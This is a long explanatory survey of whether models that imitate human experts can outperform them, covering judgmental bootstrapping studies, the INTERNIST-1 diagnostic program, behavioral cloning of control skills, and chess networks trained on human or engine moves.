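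Random weights also depend on human knowledge, since someone has to choose the cues and decide whether a higher value of each should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes regards this as what experts do best. The method suits only cues that affect the prediction in the same direction across their whole range, or that someone can rescale so that they do. Body temperature, for example, is dangerous when it is either too high or too low, so no single weight on the raw temperature would work.

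Models of experts still often outperform the experts, but given Dawes's results, most of the improvement seems to come from adding up sensible cues in the same way every time, and much less from anything particular to the expert's policy. Equal weights are therefore a good test of any claim to have captured an expert's skill in a formula. In the bankruptcy study, an even simpler rule, using only the ratio of assets to liabilities, classified 48 of the 60 companies correctly, which was better than both the officers and their models.

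### When the judge sees more than the model

In these experiments the judge and the model usually had the same information, but courtroom judges also see the defendant. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) examines more than 550,000 New York City cases in which a judge decided whether to jail a defendant until trial. Under state law, judges are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to return to court. The researchers trained one program to predict that risk from the defendant's record and the charges. They trained another to predict only whether judges would jail the defendant, without any information about who later missed court. This "predicted judge" is a machine-learning version of Goldberg's models.

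Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, so Kleinberg and colleagues needed a comparison that didn't involve releasing anyone the judges had jailed. They began with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges. They then calculated what would have happened if the predicted judge had jailed some of them, starting with those it rated most likely to be jailed, and compared the outcome with stricter judges' results on similar cases.

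The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed an additional 6.6% of defendants and had 9.9% fewer missed appearances. With the same additional jailing, the predicted judge would have reduced missed appearances by 13.4%, and the program trained on outcomes would have reduced them by 20.1%. The strictest fifth jailed an additional 22.3% and had 30.7% fewer missed appearances, compared with 39.9% fewer for the predicted judge and 49.8% fewer for the program trained on outcomes. Copying the judges therefore achieved between a third and a half of the improvement over them that was possible with outcome data.

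The predicted judge learned from many judges, so part of its advantage could have come from pooling their decisions. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a separate model on each of seven judges with large caseloads, and all seven models outperformed the actual decisions of the stricter groups of judges. This is good evidence that a model of one judge can beat judges in general. It is not quite Goldberg's test, because they did not compare each model with its own judge on that judge's cases.

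Missing information seems to have helped the model of the judges, although it harmed the copy of the dermatologist who asked patients whether their moles had changed. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges are unduly influenced by things that are not in the record, and cite research suggesting that people can give too much weight to impressions such as eye contact. A judge who always distrusts defendants who look away is making a systematic error, but a model that receives only the record cannot copy it unless something in the record indicates which defendants looked away. Similarly, the dermatologist's copy could not connect her evening mistakes with tiredness unless it was given the hour.

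The predicted judge also did better than real judges in national data on about 151,000 felony defendants from 40 urban counties. Both comparisons assume that judges are trying to predict missed appearances or new arrests. If some judges also consider a defendant's job or family, a lower rate of missed appearances is only part of what they want.

More recent systems mix the expert's judgment with other sources. To make predictions about a new population, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose "model-assisted judgmental bootstrapping", which generates training data by combining an expert's judgment with a predictive model from another domain. If the resulting model outperforms the expert, the model from the other domain may be part of the reason. Chicago Booth's *The Best Experts May Be People-Assisted Machines* describes FLAME, a system built to reason like the case managers who make decisions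 about a prison-diversion program. Its developers began with 40 reasoning templates based on experts' input. FLAME's similarity to case managers does not by itself show that it makes better decisions than they do.

### Why mistaken beliefs survive

Like other copies, a regression model of an expert keeps the expert's systematic errors. In the lens model equation, fitting a model raises Rₛ, the consistency of the expert's judgments, to 1, but doesn't change G, the match between the expert's weights and the best possible weights. In Goldberg's study, the typical clinician's judgments correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, while the best possible weights reached 0.46. The clinician's model closed only 0.03 of this 0.18 gap, and most of the rest was due to the clinician's weights.

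Using more clinicians would not have corrected many of these weights. Averaging all 29 raised G only from 0.68 to 0.72, so the group's weights had most of the same errors as the typical clinician's. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser, who warned in 1965 that modeling several judges can remove their individual peculiarities but not the misconceptions they share.

Armstrong gives an example of such a misconception. Fifteen psychiatrists predicted which of 40 newly admitted patients would become violent. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.49 with how suspicious the patients seemed, but suspiciousness had almost no relation to the assaults that followed (−0.03). A model of these psychiatrists would keep predicting violence from suspicious patients, even if it were fitted to thousands more of their predictions. It might still predict better than they did if its consistency helped more than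 the bad cue hurt.

Armstrong counts one case in which the models judged worse than the people they were based on. In that study, 116 interviewers in the Israeli military had rated 26,197 conscripts on their probability of success, and the researchers checked the ratings against later disciplinary offenses such as desertion. The interviewers favored independent men, although there is little reason to expect independence to prevent such offenses. The models gave weight to independence more consistently than the interviewers did, and their correlation with the outcome was slightly lower, at 0.216 against the interviewers' 0.230.

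Some errors don't show up in these comparisons, because a correlation depends only on how the ratings vary from case to case. A clinician who rated every patient two steps too psychotic would have the same correlation with the diagnoses as one who didn't, and the model would copy the two extra steps. That error wouldn't affect a choice of the ten best applicants from a hundred, but it would matter to a clinic that treated everyone above a fixed rating.

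An expert can record the information needed for good predictions even when a model can't learn how to use it from the expert's judgments. Dawes describes a study by Einhorn in which pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features of each biopsy, and then rated the severity of the disease. The ratings had almost no correlation with survival time. Kaufmann and Wittmann list the models of these ratings as doing no better than the pathologists. But when Einhorn fitted a regression to the actual survival times, the recorded features did predict survival.

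## Does it matter whether a copy learns from what an expert says or from what the expert does?

Goldberg fitted formulas to clinicians' ratings without asking the clinicians how they had arrived at them. Asking is the more obvious way to copy an expert. In the 1970s, engineers usually built an expert system, a program that applies knowledge written out as explicit rules or tables, by questioning a specialist and writing down the answers. An engineer could likewise ask the dermatologist which features of a mole worry her and how much. But experts can't always describe their methods, and they sometimes depart from the ones they describe, so a copy built from what an expert says can be quite different from one built from what the expert does.

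### A diagnostic program built from stated knowledge

INTERNIST-1 was meant to cover all of internal medicine. It began at the University of Pittsburgh with Jack Myers, a physician who wanted to put some of his skill into a program. The best clinicians consulted him about their hardest cases. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recounts how the computer scientist Harry Pople had Myers think aloud while solving difficult cases and analyzed his logic. The first version tried to reason from the underlying causes of disease. The team abandoned it after a year because its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings, and Myers suggested a simpler approach.

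Myers had a photographic memory, but he chose not to rely on it. A finding went into a disease's profile only if two separate research groups had reported it. For each disease, a student or other volunteer read 50 to 250 journal articles, usually over two to four weeks, and consulted other experts about anything unclear. Myers supervised the work and shaped the method, but much of INTERNIST-1's content came from the medical literature, so it was never a pure copy of him.

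By 1982 the program had profiles of more than 500 diseases and used about 3,550 possible findings. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, explain how it scored them. Each finding in a profile had an "evoking strength", for how strongly it suggested the disease, and a "frequency", for how often patients with the disease had it. Each finding also had an "import", for how badly it needed explaining in any patient. These were rough human judgments, which the program converted into points:

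| Rating | Finding present and explained (evoking strength) | Expected finding absent (frequency) | Finding present but unexplained (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | 20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | 40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | 80 | −30 | −40 |

For example, a patient might have four findings from the profile of alcoholic hepatitis. The disease gets 20 points for Mallory bodies (abnormal clumps in the liver cells), 10 for a history of alcoholism, 4 for jaundice and 1 for fever. It loses 15 points because the patient has a normal appetite, while most people with the disease lose theirs. It loses another 10 for a finding of medium importance that it doesn't explain. The total is 10.

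The program then compared the leading disease with its competitors. Two diseases counted as competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. If the leading disease was at least 90 points ahead, the program diagnosed it; otherwise it asked for more information. After each diagnosis, it set aside the findings that the disease explained and started again on the rest, so it could find several diseases in one patient.

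### How it did against physicians

Miller and colleagues tested the program on 19 cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In each case a physician, called the discussant, works through a difficult illness before learning what the pathologists found. The program received the same published findings as the discussant. The cases contained 43 major diagnoses. Miller and colleagues counted a diagnosis as tentative if it was at the top of an unresolved list.

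| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |

When both kinds of correct answer are counted, the program found 58% of the diagnoses, the clinicians 65% and the discussants 81%. The program was slightly less likely than either group to name a disease the patient didn't have. But the choice of cases favored it, because the team kept only the 19 of 42 cases in which INTERNIST-1 had a profile for every major diagnosis. It would have missed at least one diagnosis in each of the other 23.

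The program was less accurate on the test than the discussants, who were also experts. Myers did not take the test, so the results don't show whether the program was better or worse than he was.

Some of the program's errors came from gaps in its knowledge base. Profiles lacked findings or had the wrong numbers, and the program had no good way to represent the location or severity of a problem. In one case it could not tell whether the pancreas or the liver was pressing on the stomach, so it diagnosed liver cancer in a patient with pancreatitis.

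Other errors came from the way the program reasoned. The most common, with six instances, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. For example, the program diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease, and attributed the patient's low potassium to it. But low potassium helps bring on hepatic encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. The program also couldn't consider the order in which symptoms appeared or retract a diagnosis once it had made one.

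Myers co-wrote the paper that explained the potassium mistake, so he evidently understood the point. But a disease profile listed causes and effects together, without marking which was which. Pople designed a successor program that could represent the distinction, but it needed far more detailed profiles. According to Miller, Myers said he had already spent ten years on the existing profiles and did not have another "person-century" of work left in him.

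Current systems do much better on cases like these. Buckley and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, built CaBot to act as the discussant in the same journal series. OpenAI's o3, the language model behind it, ranked the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 recent cases and among its top ten in 84%. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study published in *Science* in which Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who had reference materials. The scoring differs too much for a direct comparison with INTERNIST-1. Both newer systems also use models trained on the writing of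 many people, so their success can't be attributed to any single physician.

### Skill that experts cannot put into words

Physicians can explain at least part of a diagnosis, but some skills are performed too quickly for conscious thought. In *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, Sammut (1996) calls these skills "sub-cognitive" and gives the example of a fighter pilot, who has no time to reason about each movement of the controls.

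Bratko's *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* describes an attempt to extract a skill of this kind both from what people said and from what they did. Eight students learned to control a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. They had to bring the cart to the middle of its track without letting the pole fall. They saw only four bars on a screen, and nobody told them what the bars represented. The simulation ran at one-eighth of normal speed, and each student had 150 attempts.

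Two students who had succeeded at least once then spent about a week in total trying to turn their skill into a program. They wrote several, typically about 30 lines long, but none of the programs could complete the task. The final version got the cart to the middle, but the pole fell when the program tried to slow the cart down. Yet a single line that adds up the four values with suitable weights is enough to do the task. The students reported that some of their decisions were reflexes they were probably unaware of.

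Later one of them, Andrej Zalar, gave a machine-learning program the first ten seconds of two of his own runs. After some adjustment of its settings, the program produced several sets of rules that worked, most of them much shorter than his handwritten programs. The comparison is not quite fair, because by then Zalar knew that he was balancing a pole, could watch an animation of it, and took special care to demonstrate cleanly. The learned rules worked even though they could use only the current values of the bars. The students had complained about the same restriction in their handwritten programs, because they themselves had noticed how long a value had been moving in one direction.

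The copy balanced the pole differently from Zalar. He usually kept pushing in one direction for five to eight time steps, whereas the copy changed direction about five times as often, and its movements looked more like those of the one-line formula. To get closer to his method, Bratko replaced the exact numbers with simple descriptions, such as whether the pole was leaning left or right, and added the direction of the previous push. The new rules showed a recognizable strategy of pushing one way until the pole was nearly or just upright and then reversing. They didn't specify exactly when to reverse, so Bratko had to find that out by experiment. The finished controller moved much as Zalar had.

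Bratko reports that people who had learned to operate a simulated dockside crane had similar difficulty. They wrote instructions for a novice or a program, but nobody managed to turn the instructions into a working controller. Sammut adds that, in the same research, half of the 12 volunteers learned from a moving picture of the crane and half from instruments alone, without knowing that it was a crane. Both groups did equally well, so the skill may have had little to do with understanding the machine.

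### The clean-up effect

In these early behavioral cloning experiments, a copy sometimes did better than the person who trained it. Researchers called this the clean-up effect, and Bratko writes that it appeared occasionally in every kind of task they tried.

In one experiment that Sammut describes, three people each flew a simulated plane 30 times along a set route, from takeoff to landing. The researchers made a separate copy of each pilot, because the three flew differently. Each copy consisted of decision trees, which choose an action through a series of tests such as whether the nose is more than 4 degrees above the horizon. The researchers pruned branches from the trees until the copy could no longer control the plane, then kept the smallest version that still worked. The pruning apparently removed the branches that reflected lapses of attention and unnecessary corrections, and the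 copy flew very smoothly.

The pruned trees, like Goldberg's formulas, were too simple to reproduce all of a person's inconsistency. But the researchers also used test flights to decide how far to prune, so the copies were shaped by trial and error as well as by the pilots.

Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, measured the effect for one pilot, who flew 90 level left turns in a simulated F-16. They trained copies on half of the turns. On the other half, the average deviations from the target values were:

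| | Altitude (feet) | Climb rate (feet per minute) | Bank angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 21 | 194 | 0.71 |
| Copy made with the C4.5 learning program | 34 | 94 | 0.5 |
| Copy made with the CART learning program | 14 | 104 | 0.4 |

Both copies kept the climb rate and bank angle steadier than the pilot did, but the first was worse at holding altitude. The copies' design also helped them. Camacho and Brazdil built in the idea that a pilot leaves the controls alone while everything is close to its target and makes corrections when it isn't. The copies only had to learn from the recordings which deviations called for a correction and how large it should be.

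In *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints*, Suc and Bratko (1999) started with a recording of an operator moving a container by crane in 72 seconds and built a controller that took 38. The fastest human run took 51. The recording supplied the strategy, including a rule to stop the load from swinging by speeding up the trolley as the rope's angle increased and slowing it down as the angle decreased. Much of the speed came from a separately learned model of how the crane responds to each force, and from the researchers' own knowledge of the task, which they used to work out 180 fast versions of the strategy. They ran all 180, which averaged 48 seconds, and the 38-second run was the best.

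A clone can also work well in a slower job that involves planning. Sammut describes a clone of a person who assigned workers to the stations of a telephone production line. Its developers trained it on decisions from 200 shifts and tested it on 25 simulated shifts, where it did at least as well as the person.

### Why the copies were fragile

Most attempts were less successful. Suc and Bratko write that typically well below half of the copies made by the usual method worked, and that even those could fail when the task changed slightly. Part of the problem was that the recordings contained few examples of getting back on course, because a pilot in calm air has nothing more to do after reaching the right altitude and heading. The kart-racing copy that had no examples of its driver recovering from a mistake had much the same problem. Sammut reports that Arentz made copies more robust by adding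 random turbulence to the simulator while the pilots were flying.

The usual method also had trouble learning from the best crane operators. The fastest ones let the load swing widely and then stopped it with precisely timed movements, which the copies could not reproduce. Slower, more cautious runs were by far the most useful for training, so an engineer who wanted a working copy was better off copying a less impressive operator.

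*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) attributes much of this fragility to the copies having no representation of goals. A pilot who is too low wants to climb, and can do so by raising the nose or adding power. A copy that has learned only which control movement goes with which situation cannot work out the alternative, and it can fail entirely in an unfamiliar situation. Suc and Bratko's crane controllers did have goals, because the strategy gave them a desired trolley speed and rope length at each moment. They succeeded in 162 of 180 trials in which the starting position and the angle of the rope were changed.

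### What each kind of material leaves out

Goals are also the part of a skill that people find easiest to describe. Sammut notes that skilled operators usually know what they are trying to achieve at each stage, even if they can't explain their movements. To use this knowledge in a system called CHURPS, an expert rated from 0 to 1 how strongly each control affected each goal, and the system used the ratings to choose which control to use. Bain and Sammut report that CHURPS flew more smoothly and coped better with disturbances than the behavioral clones on the same flight simulator.

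This was a success for stated knowledge, but it took more work from the expert. The original pilots had been told only to turn left until the compass heading was between 140 and 180 degrees. CHURPS also needed target values for roll, pitch, airspeed and climb speed during the turn. The expert didn't have to explain how to move the controls, because a standard control formula determined that. No similar formula exists for tasks such as noticing that a patient looks ill.

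Recorded actions and stated knowledge also differ in the errors they pass on. When the dermatologist explains how she judges moles, she will describe what she does when she is paying attention and leave out the melanomas she misses when tired. A copy that follows her description can therefore avoid those random errors without pruning or a low temperature. Her description may or may not include her systematic errors. If she wrongly believes that some feature is harmless, the mistake will probably appear in both her description and her decisions. But if she passes over pale melanomas without realizing it, only her decisions will show it, and she may sincerely tell the engineer that color makes no difference to her. Any useful sign that she responds to without being aware of it will also show up only in her decisions.

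Written statements are easier to check. Myers's volunteers checked them by looking for two independent reports of each finding. Rules learned from actions can be too long to check by reading. In the original flight experiment, the rules for the landing stage were 8,542 lines of code long.

When an expert's work consists of talking, their recorded words can be either an explanation of the work or an example of it. A coach's book describes how to coach, while a recording of a session shows what the coach asked a particular client and when the coach chose to stay silent. A clone built only from books and talks has very little material that shows the expert at work.

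## Can a chess model trained only to imitate play better than the players it copied?

Chess players leave a much fuller record of their work than coaches do. The website Lichess publishes the moves of its rated games and gives each player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% against that opponent. Researchers can therefore train a network only on players' moves, have it play games, and compare its rating with theirs.

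### When the favorite move is better than the player

At temperature 1, an exact copy can't beat its best source, so any improvement has to come from choosing among the same moves differently. The simplest way is to always play the move to which the copy gives the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues show in Proposition 2 that copies at all sufficiently low temperatures beat the best source if and only if always playing that move does.

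Proposition 3 describes a single expert for whom the condition always holds. The expert knows the best move in every position but, with probability ρ, ignores it and picks at random from all the legal moves. If there are n legal moves and only one is best, the expert plays the best one with probability

(1 − ρ) + ρ/n

and each of the others with probability ρ/n. The best move is therefore the favorite unless the expert *always* picks at random. Suppose the expert picks at random 90% of the time, in a position with 30 legal moves. The best move then has a 13% chance and each of the others has 3%. An exact copy of this terrible player would play flawless chess near temperature zero.

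Real mistakes are rarely spread so evenly, because some bad moves look good. For example, a player might meet two kinds of position, each with three possible moves. In a "clear" position, the player usually finds the best move. In a "trap", the player usually chooses the same tempting wrong move.

| | Clear position | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses the best move | 60% | 30% |
| Player chooses the two wrong moves | 20% and 20% | 70% and 0% |
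| Copy that always plays the favorite finds the best move | 100% | 0% |

If t is the share of positions that are traps, the player finds the best move in 0.6(1 − t) + 0.3t of all positions, or 0.6 − 0.3t. The copy finds it in 1 − t. The copy does better only while

1 − t > 0.6 − 0.3t, or t < 4/7

which is about 57%. The copy gains 40 percentage points in every clear position and loses 30 in every trap, so four traps cancel out three clear positions.

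At a moderate temperature, the copy can score slightly higher than the player. At temperature 0.5, it finds the best move in 82% of clear positions and 16% of traps. If 58% of the positions are traps, the player scores 42.6%, the copy that always plays the favorite scores 42.0%, and the copy at temperature 0.5 scores 43.4%. Proposition 2 covers only temperatures near zero, so it doesn't rule out such a gain.

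The example counts every position equally, whereas in a real game one lost queen can outweigh many small improvements.

### ChessFormer

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with networks they called ChessFormer. They took about a billion Lichess games from January to October 2023 and trained each network only on the games of players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each network had 50 million parameters and processed the games as text, one character at a time. The text did not include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings, and it gave each game's result only after the last move.

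The networks then played 100 games against each of three weakened levels of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. A network lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At that rating, the network with a cap of 1000 would be expected to score about 95% against the best player in its training data. Both networks exceeded their players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The network with a cap of 1500 did not clearly exceed its players at any temperature.

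The idea for the study came from Maia, an earlier set of networks introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). Each Maia network learned to predict the moves of Lichess players in one narrow rating band. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the network trained on players rated 1100–1200 played at around 1500. They compare the effect to a beginner playing in front of an auditorium full of 1000-rated players who all shout a move. Many of these players will blunder at some point in the game, but most of them will seldom blunder at the same time, so a beginner who always follows the loudest suggestion avoids most of the blunders.

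To find the source of the improvement, Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games by the network with the 1000 cap. For each move it made near temperature zero, they drew 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to just under 40%. In many positions it made little difference, but in some it added more than 5 points, presumably because the network would otherwise have risked a serious blunder.

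The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. The network still missed the engine's preferred move in about seven positions out of ten, so it had become a steadier amateur, not a master. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

Low temperature also matters for much stronger networks. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) compared versions of a chess network that plays without looking ahead. When the versions always played their most likely move, their ratings differed by only about 30 points. When they sampled their moves, the ratings differed by about 670 points, and the versions that concentrated their probability on fewer moves played better. Sampling can therefore make one network look much weaker than another even if their most likely moves are about equally good.

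### Why the third network failed

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. Sampling at a low temperature can remove random errors, but it can't add knowledge that the players lack.

They looked for support in how much players' moves varied. For about 3,000 common positions in each set of games, they calculated the normalized entropy of the moves that people played:

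H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ) / log₂ n

where p₁ to pₙ are the shares of players who chose each of the n legal moves. H is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally popular. The average was highest for the games capped at 1000, lower for those capped at 1300 and lowest for those capped at 1500. Stronger players agreed more, which left less variation for a low temperature to remove.

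This fits the explanation but is fairly weak support for it. The researchers needed more than 100 recorded moves in each position, which limited them mainly to openings and some endgames, and many decisive blunders happen in between. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the most popular move is good. The trap in the three-move example has an entropy of 0.56, and so does a position in which 70% of players find the best move and 30% choose one wrong move.

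All three networks ended up near 1500, but that is probably not the best a small network can do without seeing the board. In later matches, Badanin's general model scored 89% against the ChessFormer with the 1500 cap but only 72% against Chess-GPT, a network of the same size that also reads games as text. Different training can evidently make a network of this kind stronger than ChessFormer.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

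ChessFormer learned from many players, and averaging out their errors is only one way a model can benefit from having many sources. Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways an imitator can exceed its sources, and not all of them are available to a model that copies only one person.

*Denoising* occurs both in ChessFormer and in the experiment with 100 simulated experts who each had only 20% of the facts right. It depends on people making different errors. If those experts had shared the same misconceptions, their most common answer would have been wrong, as when most chess players fall for the same trap.

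*Selection* means taking each answer mostly from the people who know the subject. Suppose a skin doctor and an eye doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. Each scores 60% on a test split equally between the two fields. If they contribute equally to the training data on every question, a copy at temperature 1 also scores 60%. But if each doctor provides 80% of the answers in their own field, the copy scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, beating both doctors without a lower temperature.

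The rule that exact imitation can't beat the best source doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that such a copy can beat both only if

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

where E is the average over test questions, rₐ and r_b are the two experts' expected scores on a question, and gₐ and g_b are the probabilities that an answer to it in the training data came from each of them. In other words, people have to write more about what they know. In an experiment with simulated experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, a model still became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about their own subjects.

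Selection requires at least two sources and a way to tell which one to trust. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) paired the 1900-rated Maia with a network trained by playing against itself. Against a fixed opponent, Maia alone scored 0.40 points per game and the other network scored 0.35. Choosing randomly between their moves when they disagreed scored in between. Using a third network that learned from game results which move to choose raised the score to 0.54. Pure imitation has no game results to learn from, so its selection depends on how often each expert speaks about each subject.

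*Generalization* means combining facts to answer a question that no source could answer. If one expert knows who composed an opera and another knows where that composer was born, a model that learned both facts might be able to say where the opera's composer was born, though neither expert could. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on single facts from many specialists, along with 80,000 examples of two-step questions that one specialist could answer alone. The model then correctly answered 34% of the two-step questions that no specialist could, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Rewording the single facts raised this to 37%. When the model first wrote out the intermediate answer, it got more than 60% right, but they point out that this turns the task into selection, because each step is a question some specialist can answer.

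Generalization, as they define it, also requires several people, because the missing knowledge has to come from someone else. The same process might still help a model trained on one expert. If the expert's notes contained two facts that the expert had never put together, the model might connect them. Their experiments did not cover this or the discovery of entirely new skills.

### Does the copy need one expert or many?

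Abreu and colleagues conclude that a model can exceed its sources only if those sources are varied enough. But a single expert is sufficient in Proposition 3, because it assumes a different kind of error.

The expert in Proposition 3 makes a new random choice each time, so one person's record contains many different answers to the same question, and the best answer is the most common. The simulated experts of Abreu and colleagues have fixed beliefs, so each one always gives the same answer to a question, and sampling at a low temperature can't improve on it. When that answer is wrong, the correct one can become the most common only if other people's records contain it.

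A model trained to imitate games learns the same move frequencies whether the variation comes from one player or from several. Suppose ten specialists each play perfectly in a different tenth of all positions and at random in the rest. Zhang and colleagues cover this case in their Proposition 4. If there are 30 legal moves, the specialists' combined games contain the best move 13% of the time and each other move 3% of the time, the same frequencies as in the games of the single expert who picks at random 90% of the time. A low temperature gives perfect play in both cases.

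Each case therefore requires that answers to the same question vary and that the best answer be the most frequent. A real person's answers vary somewhat, because errors like those of the fingerprint examiners are partly random and partly consistent. A copy of one person can lose the random errors, but removing the consistent ones requires other people or some other source of information.

Chess adds a further obstacle: a player rarely faces the same position twice, and after about 15 moves by each side, almost every position is new. The copy therefore usually has only one example of what the player did in a position, and must estimate from similar positions what else the player might have done. How well the player's errors cancel then depends on which positions the network treats as similar. The proofs avoid this problem by assuming unlimited data.

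### Models of individual players

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, adapted Maia to individual people. They started with the version trained on players rated about 1900 and trained it further on the games of one player, repeating this for 400 players who had each played at least 20,000 games. The tuned models predicted their own player's moves 4–5 percentage points more accurately than the best-matching ordinary Maia. Further tests showed how much data this took:

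| Games by the player | Ordinary Maia's accuracy | Tuned model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

The models also reproduced some of the players' personal mistakes. They predicted blunders better than ordinary Maia did, where a blunder is a move that cuts the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. McIlroy-Young and colleagues then took 100 games by an unnamed player and looked for the model that predicted the most moves correctly. This identified the right player out of 400 in 98.3% of cases. When they used only the blunders, the share rose to 98.9%, so players' mistakes were at least as distinctive as their good moves.

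This doesn't mean that a model makes 99% of its player's blunders. Both kinds of model predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones, and over many moves a small advantage in accuracy is enough to identify a player. If a model predicts 55% of its own player's moves and 50% of a stranger's, it will get about 150 more right in 3,000 moves, while chance typically shifts the total by only about 27. Still, a mistake that a model can predict from the position is at least partly systematic. If that mistake is the player's most likely move, lowering the temperature will make the copy play it every time.

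These models need to learn little of their chess ability from the player they copy. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a network on one person's games from random settings, instead of starting from Maia, its predictions were much worse. Newer methods rely on other people even more. *Learning to Imitate with Less* first tunes a network to many players with long records, then represents a new player as a blend of the most similar ones. The new player's own games adjust only this description, not the rest of the network. With 20 games, accuracy rose from about 51% to 53%. The paper considers this substantial because even the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position, so accuracy can't get close to 100%.

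For comparison, Maia-3, the best general predictor of human moves, predicts 57.1% of moves on a standard test, using the players' ratings but not their identities. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to ChessFormer, presents the model.

Top players have been harder to copy. McIlroy-Young and colleagues did not get the same improvement for grandmasters, and they suspect that the strongest players' moves are so close to optimal that ordinary engines already predict them well. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) adapted a later version of Maia to 16 famous players, including Fischer, Karpov and Kasparov. Average accuracy at predicting their moves rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. Letting the models look ahead before moving made their overall mix of moves more like the players' but cut accuracy to 26.3%.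 The researchers caution that part of the apparent gain in likeness may come from how their method smooths out differences.

### Can a model of one player beat that player?

Nobody appears to have tested this. The studies of individual players mostly measure how well a model predicts moves, not how well it plays.

The 14 one-player models made by Badanin come closest to a test, because Badanin also measured their strength. Each played 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish, always choosing its most likely move. Their ratings ranged from 1850 to 1910, compared with 1890 for the general model they started from. Ten of the models were based on current top players, whose official ratings run from 2757 to 2823. The two sets of ratings use different scales, so the difference between them would be misleading. But Maia-3 reached 2271 on the scale used for the models, well above all 14, and the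 real players would almost certainly beat the models based on them.

These models are a poor test of the theory, however, because most of them barely learned to copy their players. Tuning changed the share of moves that matched the player's own by between −0.5 and +3.2 percentage points, and Badanin writes that it "mostly failed". He blames a shortage of data, since the largest personal collection contained about 2 million positions and the general model had trained on 78 billion.

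The share of moves matched rose most for the model of Hikaru Nakamura, from 54.0% to 57.2%, but this model also lost the most strength, and its rating fell to 1850. Badanin takes this as a sign that fitting a player's style more closely makes a model weaker. The other models provide little evidence for this. The models of Vincent Keymer and Anatoly Karpov improved their match rates by 2.9 and 2.4 percentage points, and their ratings of 1887 and 1905 were about the same as the general model's.

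A model of a weak amateur might well beat that amateur, since a Maia trained on players rated 1100–1200 plays at around 1500. But if the model started from a network trained on 1900-rated players, a win could come from that earlier training rather than from what it learned from the amateur. A proper test would have the player, the tuned model and the untuned network all play the same opponents under the same time limits. The tuned model would also have to play at both temperature 1 and near zero to test whether any gain came from consistency alone.

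### A network with one engine as its teacher

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) directly compares networks with the chess engine they copied. The researchers trained the networks at Google DeepMind to play like Stockfish 16 without looking ahead. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. The networks learned to predict these estimates, then played the move with the highest predicted value.

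Strictly speaking, this is distillation and not behavioral cloning, because the networks learned how good the teacher considered every move, including the ones it would never play. People made the moves that led to the positions, but all the judgments came from Stockfish. In a tournament among several programs, the largest network still rated well below its teacher:

| | Tournament rating | Chess puzzles solved |
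|---|---|---|
| Largest network (270 million parameters) | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

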